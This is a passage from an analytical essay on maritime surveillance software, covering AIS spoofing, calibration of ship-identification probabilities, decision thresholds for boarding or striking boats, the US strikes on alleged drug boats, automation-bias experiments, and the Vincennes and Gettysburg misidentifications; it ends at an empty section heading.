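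Independent sensors are the strongest defence, because a deceiver has to fool all of them at once. In UKMTO's August figures, crews sent in 24 reports of interference in 30 days, far fewer than the number of anomalous positions, but the two sets of data clustered in the same places. One came from people on the bridge and the other from software looking at positions and speeds, so their agreement is good evidence of where the interference was. It is much weaker evidence of how many ships were affected, since UKMTO notes that many crews never report.

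Radar data is less independent than it seems, because a patrol ship's radar measures where a contact lies relative to the ship. If interference has shifted the ship's own calculated position by ten miles, the calculated position of every contact shifts with it. The European Union's maritime security centre has warned that the disruption in the Gulf also affected radar and communications (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*).

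Physical checks are easy to run and catch many false tracks. UKMTO looks for ships whose AIS positions and speeds don't fit normal commercial traffic. In March 2026, interference off the United Arab Emirates made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards the strait. Schuler reports that analysts at the tracking service MarineTraffic found that these movements didn't match the headings the ships reported. Jamming usually leaves such contradictions, but a careful forger who moves an imaginary tanker at 13 knots along a sensible route leaves none. The Khat Shekan was exposed only by its missing IMO number and lack of recorded history.

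The third defence is to let the model consider that a source may be false, as Zlatsin's model did with unreliable informants. Suppose AIS places a tanker at a spot where a coastal radar, which detects 95% of tankers at that range, shows nothing. If the AIS position were false, the radar would show nothing there 90% of the time, since some other ship might happen to be at the spot. A program that takes AIS as true can conclude only that the radar missed a tanker. A program that allows for false positions gives an answer that depends on how common they are:

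| Share of AIS positions that are false | Probability that this one is false |
|---|---|
| 2% (quiet waters) | 27% |
| 30% (near an interference hotspot) | 89% |

The model has to allow for a single cause producing many false positions. If one transmitter shifts the reported positions of fifty ships in the same direction, the model should treat their AIS reports as one piece of evidence, even though the reports agree with each other.

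Another way to detect manipulation is to train several kinds of model on the same data and check whether they disagree. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School tested this by training eight standard models to predict ship types from Coast Guard AIS tracks, then altering the data by varying amounts. Some models did much worse on the altered data. One lost 70% more performance when the researchers shifted the data in one direction than when they shifted it equally far in the other. The best model fell only from 100% accuracy to 99.7%. The 100% score is suspiciously good, especially as the team also found military and passenger ships hard to classify, and the model may have been tested on tracks it was trained on. The method should expose small alterations designed to mislead one model, but it would do little against a wholly false identity with a believable track, because all eight models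 would receive the same false AIS data and probably agree.

### Finding out who was right

Checking calibration requires knowing what actually happened, which is rarely possible at sea. Even the record of attacks on ships is incomplete. *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that, according to UKMTO in October 2026, most of the vessels hit in the Gulf region were not reporting to it. UKMTO also knew of other incidents that it couldn't verify well enough to count. Counts of ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz also differed. UKMTO counted 254 in a week, 212 of them from American reports that it could not independently check, while the American commander gave a figure of about 400, perhaps for slightly different dates. In November, JMIC (2026), a centre that shares warnings with the shipping industry, reported single or low double digits a day from independent tracking,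 compared with about 34 a day from American data.

The known answers come from a biased sample. Coastguards board the ships that look suspicious, so the lower rows of the reliability table stay empty. If a service boards only ships that its software scored above 80%, it will never learn how many of the ships scored at 10% were smugglers. Checking some ships at random would correct this. An aircraft already on patrol could photograph a few randomly chosen contacts from each probability band, and within a season the service would have a fair test of how well its software identifies ships. Boarding random fishing boats to test judgments of intent is much harder to justify, legally and otherwise, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a boat's purpose was innocent.

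Tests on labelled data, where the right answers are already recorded, can compare programs fairly and expose gross overconfidence. The programs' probabilities may not carry over to the sea, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of interesting cases. Suppose half the boats in a test are smugglers, and 90% of the boats that the program scores at 90% are smugglers. The evidence behind such a score multiplies the odds of smuggling by nine. On a coast where one boat in 21 is a smuggler, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:20 to 9:20, a probability of 31%. Engineers can correct this by replacing the test set's prior with the local one, if they know it. For a related reason, the Naval Postgraduate School's researchers asked for more data from outside American coastal waters, because their records held too few cases of smuggling, illegal fishing or military reconnaissance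 to test on.

A naval exercise allows the software's probabilities to be checked against the truth, because the organisers know the position, identity and orders of every ship taking part. They can have crews switch off AIS, broadcast false names or change course as soon as they stop transmitting, and can jam navigation signals where it is safe and legal. They can also test the network by sending one track round three headquarters and back to see whether its probability rises without new evidence. The organisers should freeze the software's figures before anybody reveals the answers, and record which version produced them.

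If software identifies twenty ships once a day during a five-day exercise, it produces 100 results. But a ship that confuses the software on Monday will probably confuse it again on Tuesday, so the results provide less evidence than 100 independent cases would. The smugglers in an exercise are also naval crews following a script, and they may behave as officers imagine smugglers do. An exercise can therefore show that the software fails against a trick the navy has thought of, but not how often real crews use that trick.

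On this evidence, premise 3 holds best for positions, because each new contact tests the last prediction and a navy can run the check daily. It could hold for identities if services photographed enough ships at random and kept the results, but none of the programmes described so far has published such a record. For intent, the confirmed answers are too few and too skewed to check a percentage against, so it only expresses assumptions. An 80% chance of smuggling cannot be taken to mean that four in five such boats are smugglers.

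### The analysts' own record

Defenders of the software can fairly reply that navies seldom score their analysts either. When an analyst writes that a tanker is "probably" transferring cargo, the word might mean 55% to her and 90% to the officer who reads it, and nobody can calculate a Brier score without a numerical probability. Demanding proof of calibration from the software but not from the analyst would favour the analyst's method only because it is older.

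The missing record is a reason to test both the analysts and the software, but it doesn't make the software's probabilities safe to rely on. A flaw in a program recurs on every watch that runs the same version, whereas thirty analysts tend to make different mistakes, some of which their colleagues catch. Unlike an analyst's verbal estimate, a number can also set off an alert with no person involved, and people may rely on a precise figure more than they should. But engineers can correct a program and run it again on last month's recordings, while an analyst who has seen the answers can't be fairly retested on the same material.

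The service can compare its analysts fairly with the software by keeping a log. For each contact due to be photographed, the analyst records a name and a percentage before seeing the software's answer, which goes into the same log. After a few hundred photographs, the service can draw up one reliability table for the analysts and another for the software. If the software scores 0.20 and the analysts 0.24 on the same ships (lower is better), a commander has good grounds for preferring the software's identifications in those waters until the traffic changes.

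## How sure is sure enough to act

Premise 4 is that commanders decide better when they have the software's probabilities. A probability only helps commanders who know how high it must be before they act, and that threshold depends on the action. An 80% chance that a boat is smuggling is more than enough to send an aircraft and may be enough to send a boarding party, but it is poor justification for firing a missile.

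Let p be the probability that a boat is smuggling. A coastguard that acts makes a mistake if the boat is honest, which has a probability of 1 − p and a cost of C1. A coastguard that holds back makes a mistake if the boat is smuggling, which has a probability of p and a cost of C2. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

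Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they can be measured in any unit. The coastguard should act above 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, but wait for 90% if acting wrongly is nine times as bad as holding back wrongly. The formula assumes that p is calibrated.

### 218 alerts

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 vessels in an area are smuggling, and a program flags 90% of the smugglers and 2% of the other vessels. It produces 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, because the other vessels far outnumber the smugglers. This means about 8% of its alerts are correct. If 200 of the 10,000 vessels were smuggling, about 48% of the same program's alerts would be correct.

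Whether 8% is enough depends on the action. The costs below are invented, with one unit being the cost of a wasted look by a patrol aircraft:

| Action | Cost if the boat is honest (C1) | Cost of holding back if it is smuggling (C2) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an aircraft to look | 1 | 20 | 1 ÷ 21 = 5% |
| Board the boat | 30 | 10 | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |

In a wrongful boarding, people on either side may get hurt, the crew loses a night's fishing, and the service may owe compensation. Holding back is less risky at this stage than it was before the aircraft flew, because a patrol that has found the boat can still follow it and ask the police to meet it in harbour.

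An alert therefore justifies a look but not a boarding. Looking at all 218 boats wastes 200 units on honest ones and saves 18 × 20 = 360. Boarding all 218 would lose 6,000 units through wrongful boardings and save only 180.

The aircraft's look is also a second check. Suppose its crew reports suspicious signs, such as stacked fuel drums and no nets, on 90% of smugglers and 2% of honest boats. That leaves about 16 smugglers and 4 honest boats, so each of these 20 boats has an 80% chance of being a smuggler, which is enough to board. But the second check also wrongly clears two more smugglers, so the service catches 16 of the original 20 smugglers.

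This works only if the two checks are independent, meaning that honest boats that set off the alert are no more likely than other honest boats to look suspicious from the air. That may well be false. A fisherman who works far offshore at night may trigger the software by his route and also carry extra fuel. If 20% of the wrongly flagged boats look suspicious from the air, 40 honest boats remain under suspicion along with the 16 smugglers, and the probability that any one of them is a smuggler is only 29%.

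### What a commander gives up

The threshold compares acting with holding back, but a commander can often wait and learn more. Suppose a cutter is close enough to board a boat now. Waiting an hour for a photograph would settle whether the boat is smuggling and cost 1 unit, but there is a 20% chance of losing the boat in the meantime. These are the expected costs:

| Probability of smuggling | Board now | Let it go | Wait an hour |
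|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 |

The option to wait raises the threshold for boarding from 75% to about 91%. The threshold falls as the risk of losing the boat rises, and at a 50% risk it is 83%. Waiting is also less attractive because a real photograph would rarely settle the question. The commander's decision therefore depends on both the risk of losing the boat and what another hour might reveal.

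In some cases the harm grows while the watch waits. A ship dragging its anchor may reach another cable within the hour. The least disruptive response is to radio the ship and ask its crew to check the anchor. If a broken cable is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary call, the watch should call once the probability of a break reaches about 0.1%.

A commander also has to divide an aircraft's time between searching widely and looking closely. In ten hours, an aircraft that spends 15 minutes on each flagged boat can inspect 40 of the 218 and should find about three smugglers. It could instead start with a 30-second radar image of every flagged boat, which would take nearly two hours. If the images rule out 80% of the honest boats and 10% of the smugglers, the crew then has time to inspect 32 of the remaining 56 boats closely and should find about nine smugglers.

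The costs change from day to day. If the same aircraft may also have to search for a missing yacht, a wasted look might cost 3 units instead of 1. The threshold for looking then rises to 13%, so the 8% alerts no longer justify a flight.

A single threshold for every action is easier to teach and audit, but in this example neither 75% nor 5% works. At 75%, headquarters would discard all 218 alerts, including the 18 that were smugglers. At 5%, it would send boarding parties to 200 honest boats. Separate thresholds for looking, hailing, following and boarding avoid both problems, but someone has to agree on how serious each kind of mistake is at each step and keep those judgments consistent.

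Small errors near the threshold matter little. At 74%, boarding has an expected loss of 7.8 and holding back 7.4, so a commander who makes the wrong choice adds only 0.4 to the expected loss. Errors in estimating the losses themselves matter more. If the loss from a wrongful boarding could be anywhere from 20 to 60, the threshold for boarding could be anywhere from 67% to 86%, and a boat at 80% could fall on either side.

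### Legal standards in words

The law of the sea states its thresholds in words rather than numbers. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas only with "reasonable ground for suspecting" that the ship is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or really has the warship's own nationality.

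Suspected drug smuggling does not by itself entitle a navy to board a foreign boat in international waters. A navy that is 80% sure a properly registered Ecuadorian boat is carrying cocaine still needs Ecuador's consent to board it, unless a treaty already grants that consent. The UN's 1988 convention on drug trafficking sets out how to request it. But many smuggling boats fly no flag and carry no papers, and a navy may board a boat that it reasonably suspects of being stateless. In those cases, the legal decision depends on the probability that the boat is stateless, which a program built to detect smuggling may never calculate.

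Article 110 also works in stages. The warship sends an officer to check the ship's papers, and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation.

The convention gives no percentage for "reasonable ground". The US Supreme Court has said that a similar phrase in American police law, "reasonable suspicion", requires considerably less than proof that wrongdoing is more likely than not. If naval lawyers read Article 110 the same way, the law would allow some boardings that a commander using the 75% threshold would refuse. But courts also expect an officer to cite facts about the particular suspect. A commander could cite a photograph of fuel drums on a boat without nets, but a score of 8% that mostly reflects how common smugglers are would give him few such facts.

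The rules are stricter before a wartime attack. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian, to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. For operations at sea, it requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

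These rules are closer to the calculation about waiting than to a fixed threshold. If another drone pass could settle the matter with little risk of losing the target, a commander who is 95% sure has not met the duty to verify.

### The American strikes on small boats

Since 2 September 2025, in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, American forces have been destroying small boats they accuse of carrying drugs. The 73rd attack the military disclosed came on 30 November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another on 5 December brought the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). News agencies' counts differ slightly.

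The US government says it knows whom it is attacking. General Francis Donovan, the head of US Southern Command, which runs the strikes, told Congress that the military chooses targets by what a boat is doing and whether the people aboard belong to a "designated terrorist organization", according to the Lead Inspector General's quarterly report to Congress, *Operation Southern Spear* (2026). *Hegseth Ordered Second Strike to Kill Caribbean Boat Survivors* (2025) quotes Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "every trafficker we kill is affiliated with" such an organisation. The Justice Department argues in a secret memo that the United States is in an armed conflict with these groups. A Pentagon report found that the strikes had killed no civilians. Officials quoted in Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) called this finding a "joke".

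Officials also say the strikes work. A year into the campaign, one said that illicit traffic at sea had fallen by 65% in the western Caribbean and 60% in the eastern (*Officials Provide Update on Operation Southern Spear 1 Year After Its Launch*, Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2026). Boat traffic may have fallen without reducing the flow of drugs, because experts cited by the inspector general say traffickers have moved cocaine to land routes and container ships. In March 2026 Donovan told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that he could offer no measures of effectiveness, that boat strikes "aren't the answer", and that they were probably not the most effective tool.

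Isacson and Walsh (2026) make the critics' case most fully in *Killing Spree*, published by the Washington Office on Latin America, a human-rights advocacy group. They argue that the United States is not at war with the cartels, that the people on the boats are therefore civilians, and that killing them is murder even if they were carrying cocaine. On this view, better evidence about a boat would not make a strike lawful.

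They also dispute the evidence. The Washington Post reported that the order for the campaign does not require the military to identify anyone aboard, only to have "reasonable certainty" that the adult males are members of a listed group or affiliated with one. Isacson and Walsh consider this a lower standard than the "near certainty" that the Obama administration set for drone strikes on suspected militants. No public document puts a percentage on either phrase.

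The reported standard is weak even if "reasonable certainty" means a high percentage, because "affiliated" is so broad. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a boatman belongs to a listed group and a 95% chance that he has dealt with someone who does. If such dealings count as affiliation, the probability that he is affiliated rises from 30% to 95% without any new evidence. Members of Congress say briefers never explained the limits of the term, and one understood that an affiliate could be three steps removed from a member. Senator Tim Kaine, who has seen the three criteria for a strike, says evidence of drugs aboard is not one of them.

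The number of people aboard matters too. If the military is 90% sure about each of four men, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all four is 66%.

The best public figure for how often suspicion proves wrong comes from ordinary policing by the US Coast Guard, which found no contraband on about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion of smuggling over 13 months in 2024 and 2025. The error rate for the strikes may be lower, because the military may pick its targets with better intelligence and because some crews throw their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard boards. But Isacson and Walsh count 67 boats struck by mid-July 2026, and if the strikes were wrong as often, about 13 of those boats were carrying no drugs. Few survivors have been available to question, and American forces sent the three they rescued to other countries without charging them.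 Representative Adam Smith says he told Pentagon officials that "you need less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them".

The threshold formula supports Smith's complaint. If a cutter can stop the boat, C2, the harm from holding fire, is only the loss of whatever a strike would achieve beyond a boarding, not the harm of letting the drugs through. Between April and June 2026, the Coast Guard made 25 drug interdictions, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 people. In the same months, the military struck at least 19 boats and killed about 56 people. If killing the crew of an honest boat is 1,000 times as bad as boarding a smuggler's boat instead of striking it, the threshold for a strike is 99.9%.

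When no cutter can reach a boat, holding fire has worse consequences, so the threshold for firing falls. But the government partly controls whether a cutter is close enough. The Coast Guard had an average of five cutters a day in the area in August and September 2025, and about two a day in the spring of 2026. Southern Command told the inspector general earlier in 2026 that it could not publicly describe how it chooses between a strike and a boarding.

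Waiting to act can carry little risk. In the first strike, American forces hit the boat, then fired again forty-one minutes later and killed two survivors, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*. Just Security also reports that one version of events had the men in contact with other cartel boats, but members of Congress who watched the video described two shirtless men on capsized wreckage. If that description is right, the men had no way to escape, and American forces could have waited for a ship to pick them up at almost no risk.

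No public evidence shows that automated fusion chose any of these targets. *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, a Substack post by theiceman, makes a circumstantial case that it helped. Southern Command has for years had Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor feeds and detects objects. A former adviser to the command says it once used Maven to find a drug boat that a crew then boarded. The command refuses to say whether Maven played a part in the strikes. Donovan told senators that "there were only humans involved" in choosing a target, though he added that data was helping them. His answer could be true even if software found the boat before people decided to strike it. An unnamed source said that Special Operations Command, whose forces carried out the first strike, was adamant that it had not used Maven.

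### Whether lives fit on the scale

Many people will object to putting a dead fisherman and a shipment of cocaine into the same formula. The two losses differ in kind, and there is no established exchange rate between them. They also fall on different people. A mistaken strike harms a family in Venezuela or Colombia, while the officials who set the ratio, and the public they mean to protect, bear almost none of that harm.

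The usual reply is that any rule that sometimes permits a strike on uncertain evidence already implies a ratio, whether or not anyone writes it down. If t is the threshold, the ratio is t ÷ (1 − t):

| Strike when the probability exceeds | How many times worse a wrongful strike is than wrongly holding fire |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

An official who would strike on "reasonable certainty", and counts 95% as reasonably certain, is treating the death of an honest crew as at most 19 times as bad as failing to strike a smuggler. If he rejects that figure, he should either raise the threshold or explain why the strike achieves so much more than a boarding. If he refuses to name a number, his decisions will still imply the same ratio, but it will be harder for anyone to challenge.

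The reply works against someone who wants to strike on suspicion without doing the arithmetic, but not against someone who would never kill on suspicion, because that person's threshold is 100% and no report from the sea reaches it. It also doesn't answer Isacson and Walsh's main argument. The formula gives how sure one must be that a man is a smuggler before striking him, but it assumes that striking a real smuggler is right. If killing an unarmed courier is wrong even when his cargo is in plain view, no probability makes the strike right, and improving the software's estimate would not help.

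## How people use and misuse the machine's answer

A threshold for action is useful only if the people on watch give the software's probability the weight it deserves. They can give it too much or too little, and after years of relying on it they may no longer be able to do the work without it.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it as carefully as the evidence calls for. A watchstander makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as confirming the software's name for a tanker when the photograph shows a different hull. Ignoring a suspicious boat because the software raised no alert is an error of omission. Trusting a program that turns out to be wrong isn't always bias. If a program is right 95% of the time and nothing on the display contradicts it, following it is sensible.

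The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, preferring one's own judgment to that of a machine with a better record. Skill loss is a decline in what a person can do unaided, and it may cause no trouble until the software fails.

A single wrong identification looks much the same whether automation bias, aversion to the machine's advice or loss of skill caused it. A service can tell these apart by testing the same analyst with wrong advice, right advice and no advice. If she follows the wrong advice against the evidence, she has automation bias. If she rejects the right advice, she is averse to the machine's advice. If her unaided score falls from one year to the next, she is losing skill.

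An analyst improves a good program's results only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, and even a good analyst can make the results worse. Suppose the software names 100 ships and gets 90 right. If she then corrects four mistakes and spoils eight right answers, only 86 are right.

### Experiments on reliance

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice when identifying aircraft. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In the real rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI program or human analyst, described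 as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their first answer.

When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this.

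But the recommendations were right only about half the time, whatever the label. There were two possible answers, so about half of the recommendations contradicted the participant, and changing 25% of answers means giving way in roughly half of all disagreements. The participants had also averaged only 2.65 right out of five in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing does no worse by following a program that is supposed to be well tested, so much of this deference may not have been bias.

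In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers assessed errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
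|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. Only about half of that advice was wrong, so people followed wrong advice at about twice those rates. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the public followed it 18% of the time and the cadets 8%.

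Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to good advice. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, but the second looks doubtful. The AI's advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right would already have given the right answer in most of the rounds where the AI was right, so many of the "rejections" were probably cases where they agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

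The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Trained people may pay attention to how reliable a system is supposed to be, which premise 4 requires. But the labels were false, since both kinds of adviser were equally poor. The same habit would mislead a watch officer if the software's confidence scores were too high.

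Horowitz and Kahn had defended surveying ordinary people by arguing that they had no reason to expect military staff to do this task differently. The cadets' results are evidence against that, though the two surveys were three years apart and the groups differed in more than training. Cadets are also not watchstanders, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

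The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. A watchstander uses one system for months, learns some of its faults, and works in a team whose members can correct or mislead one another. Short experiments with lay people can show whether changing one thing, such as a label, changes how much people rely on advice, but not how often a tired crew will do the same at sea. The aircraft test also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants always answered before any advice arrived, and a 12-minute survey can't measure skill loss.

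Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds at sea, better software will make fewer mistakes, but the watch will find each remaining one harder to catch.

### Are two heads better than one?

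*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed greater gains. The combination did better when people alone outperformed the AI than when the AI outperformed them.

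Analysts may still be better off with software, because a team that does worse than the better of its two members can still do better than the analyst alone. The result is a bigger problem for a service that has already shown its software to be better than its analysts and keeps an analyst in the process to improve accuracy. The experiments were done before May 2024, when AI was much weaker, and as software improves, it outperforms analysts more often.

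Average accuracy, however, treats all mistakes as equal. A person who wrongly changes ten ship identifications but stops one missile aimed at an airliner lowers the score and does far more good than harm. A navy may reasonably keep someone involved to prevent such strikes, but it should test whether that person does prevent them. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) similarly argues that American intelligence agencies should assess the decisions people and AI reach together. Testing the software alone can't show whether its users follow its mistakes or discard its best answers.

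### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, displays and missiles, recorded its measurements and its operators' button presses, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew had reported. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

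| Time since detection | Distance from the ship | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 47 nautical miles | Aircraft at 900 feet | Unidentified, assumed hostile |
| About 3 minutes | 40 miles | Civilian transponder code | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| About 5 minutes | 20 miles | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Still an F-14 |
| About 7 minutes | 15 to 9 miles | Still climbing, to over 13,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |

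The F-14 label probably came from a single radio reply. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to coded radio signals from ships, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used a particular military code. An operator received that code once when he signaled the new contact. His equipment didn't follow a moving aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand, and it was still set to the area of the airfield, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

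Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and that people had to judge it. Aegis did measure the aircraft's height correctly. Several people didn't look at that measurement, but nobody is known to have distrusted it. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but the investigation did not find this.

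The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the command team, repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have shown a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, and that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain's chief air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Captain William Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen, which could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time.

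Confusion over track numbers may have made things worse. According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), Rogers asked about the airliner by the number 4474. By then the computers had matched the airliner to the track that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was reporting as 4131, and had given 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

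*The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the swapped numbers as only one possible explanation. The swap would explain the answer Rogers received, but would less easily explain the coordinator's repeated reports about the approaching aircraft.

If Cox is right, the software correctly recognised that two tracks were one aircraft, and the danger came from reusing the old number within minutes, while people were still saying it aloud. Fusion software routinely merges tracks, so this risk grows with automation. A simple precaution is to keep a retired number out of use for several hours and have the display redirect anyone who enters it to the current one.

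The clearest over-reliance on a machine occurred aboard Sides. Her captain, Commander David Carlson, had a less capable radar than Vincennes. He warned the aircraft by radio and pointed his missile radar at it to provoke a reaction. It didn't react, gave off no signals typical of an F-14 and kept climbing, so he concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave her crew a better picture than he had.

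Automated fusion could have helped by combining the evidence while the crew was busy with the gunboats. Suppose that, before any other evidence, the odds that an aircraft leaving that airfield is an attacker are 1 to 4, and that an attacker ignores radio warnings 90% of the time and an airliner 50%. The figures are invented, as are the likelihood ratios for the military reply and the change in height:

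| Evidence about height | Software assumes the reply came from this aircraft (ratio 60) | Software allows for a stray reply (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady climb, as Aegis recorded (ratio 1/18) | 60% | 7% |
| Descent, as the crew reported (ratio 30) | 99.9% | 98% |

At 7%, firing does less expected harm only if a hit on the cruiser would be more than 13 times as bad as destroying an airliner. But the software reaches 7% only if it takes the height directly from the radar and allows for a stray reply. If it used the coordinator's spoken report for the height instead, it would make the mistake look almost certainly right.

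Crowe doubted that better information would have changed the outcome. The aircraft had left an airfield that military jets also used, it was flying straight at the ship, and it didn't answer warnings. Without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the crew would have acted the same way. By the time Rogers heard of a possible threat, he had about four minutes left, and effectively had less than one minute to decide.

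The regional command had chosen that default label. Its guidance was to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", which amounts to a very high prior probability that the track is hostile. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, said he would have the guidance corrected. If engineers had put the same rule into fusion software, a correct altitude on the screen might not have been enough to overcome it.

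### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet just after its crew of two ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking the carrier group for hours, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

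Unlike the Vincennes crew, Gettysburg's watch was working with faulty identification equipment. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) summarises the faults that investigators found. Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, kept dropping out. The friend-or-foe system, which sends queries to aircraft transponders, showed old replies, failed to display some secure ones and didn't always match replies to the right track. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to land a helicopter, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. The cruiser had recently had a major modernisation, so the faults weren't simply due to old equipment.

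The operators who fired were part of a new watch that had taken over while the jets were returning, and they did not know about the fault in the friend-or-foe system, The Washington Times (2025) reports. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the friend-or-foe system were working properly, according to Marine Corps Times.

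This was a form of automation bias, because the crew relied on the lack of a reply from a system that was partly broken. Suppose there are four returning jets in the air for every incoming missile. Missiles never reply to a friend-or-foe signal, and friendly jets with working equipment fail to reply only 1% of the time. A contact that doesn't reply then has a 96% chance of being a missile. If faults cause 40% of friendly replies to be missed, that chance is only 38%.

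Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* describes a safeguard that should have prevented the shooting. Before any launch, the system automatically requests a secure friendly reply from the target and blocks the launch if it receives one. A fault that hides the reply therefore also removes the protection. A better safeguard would test the equipment on aircraft the crew knows to be friendly and warn the captain if their replies don't appear.

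Fusion software could have helped by using evidence that doesn't depend on transponders: how many jets the carrier was still waiting for, where each had been when the network last worked, and whether the contact was flying like an aircraft about to land. But it would have received much of this over the same failing links. It might have helped most by keeping a plain notice on the screen, through the change of watch, that transponder replies from friendly aircraft were unreliable.

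Some people did have better information. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile at 11:25 p.m. Zulu time, and somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes, and other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Displays cannot fix these failures to hear or act on warnings.

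The investigation found that the captain had lost track of the situation, that his team couldn't help him regain it, and that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. According to a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, watchstanders across the group knew enough, and had enough time, to stop the shooting, but they didn't give the captain "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a mistake until somebody acts.

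U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of joint training and poor cohesion. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Navy officials say they have since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and introduced 15 training initiatives.

### Who checks what

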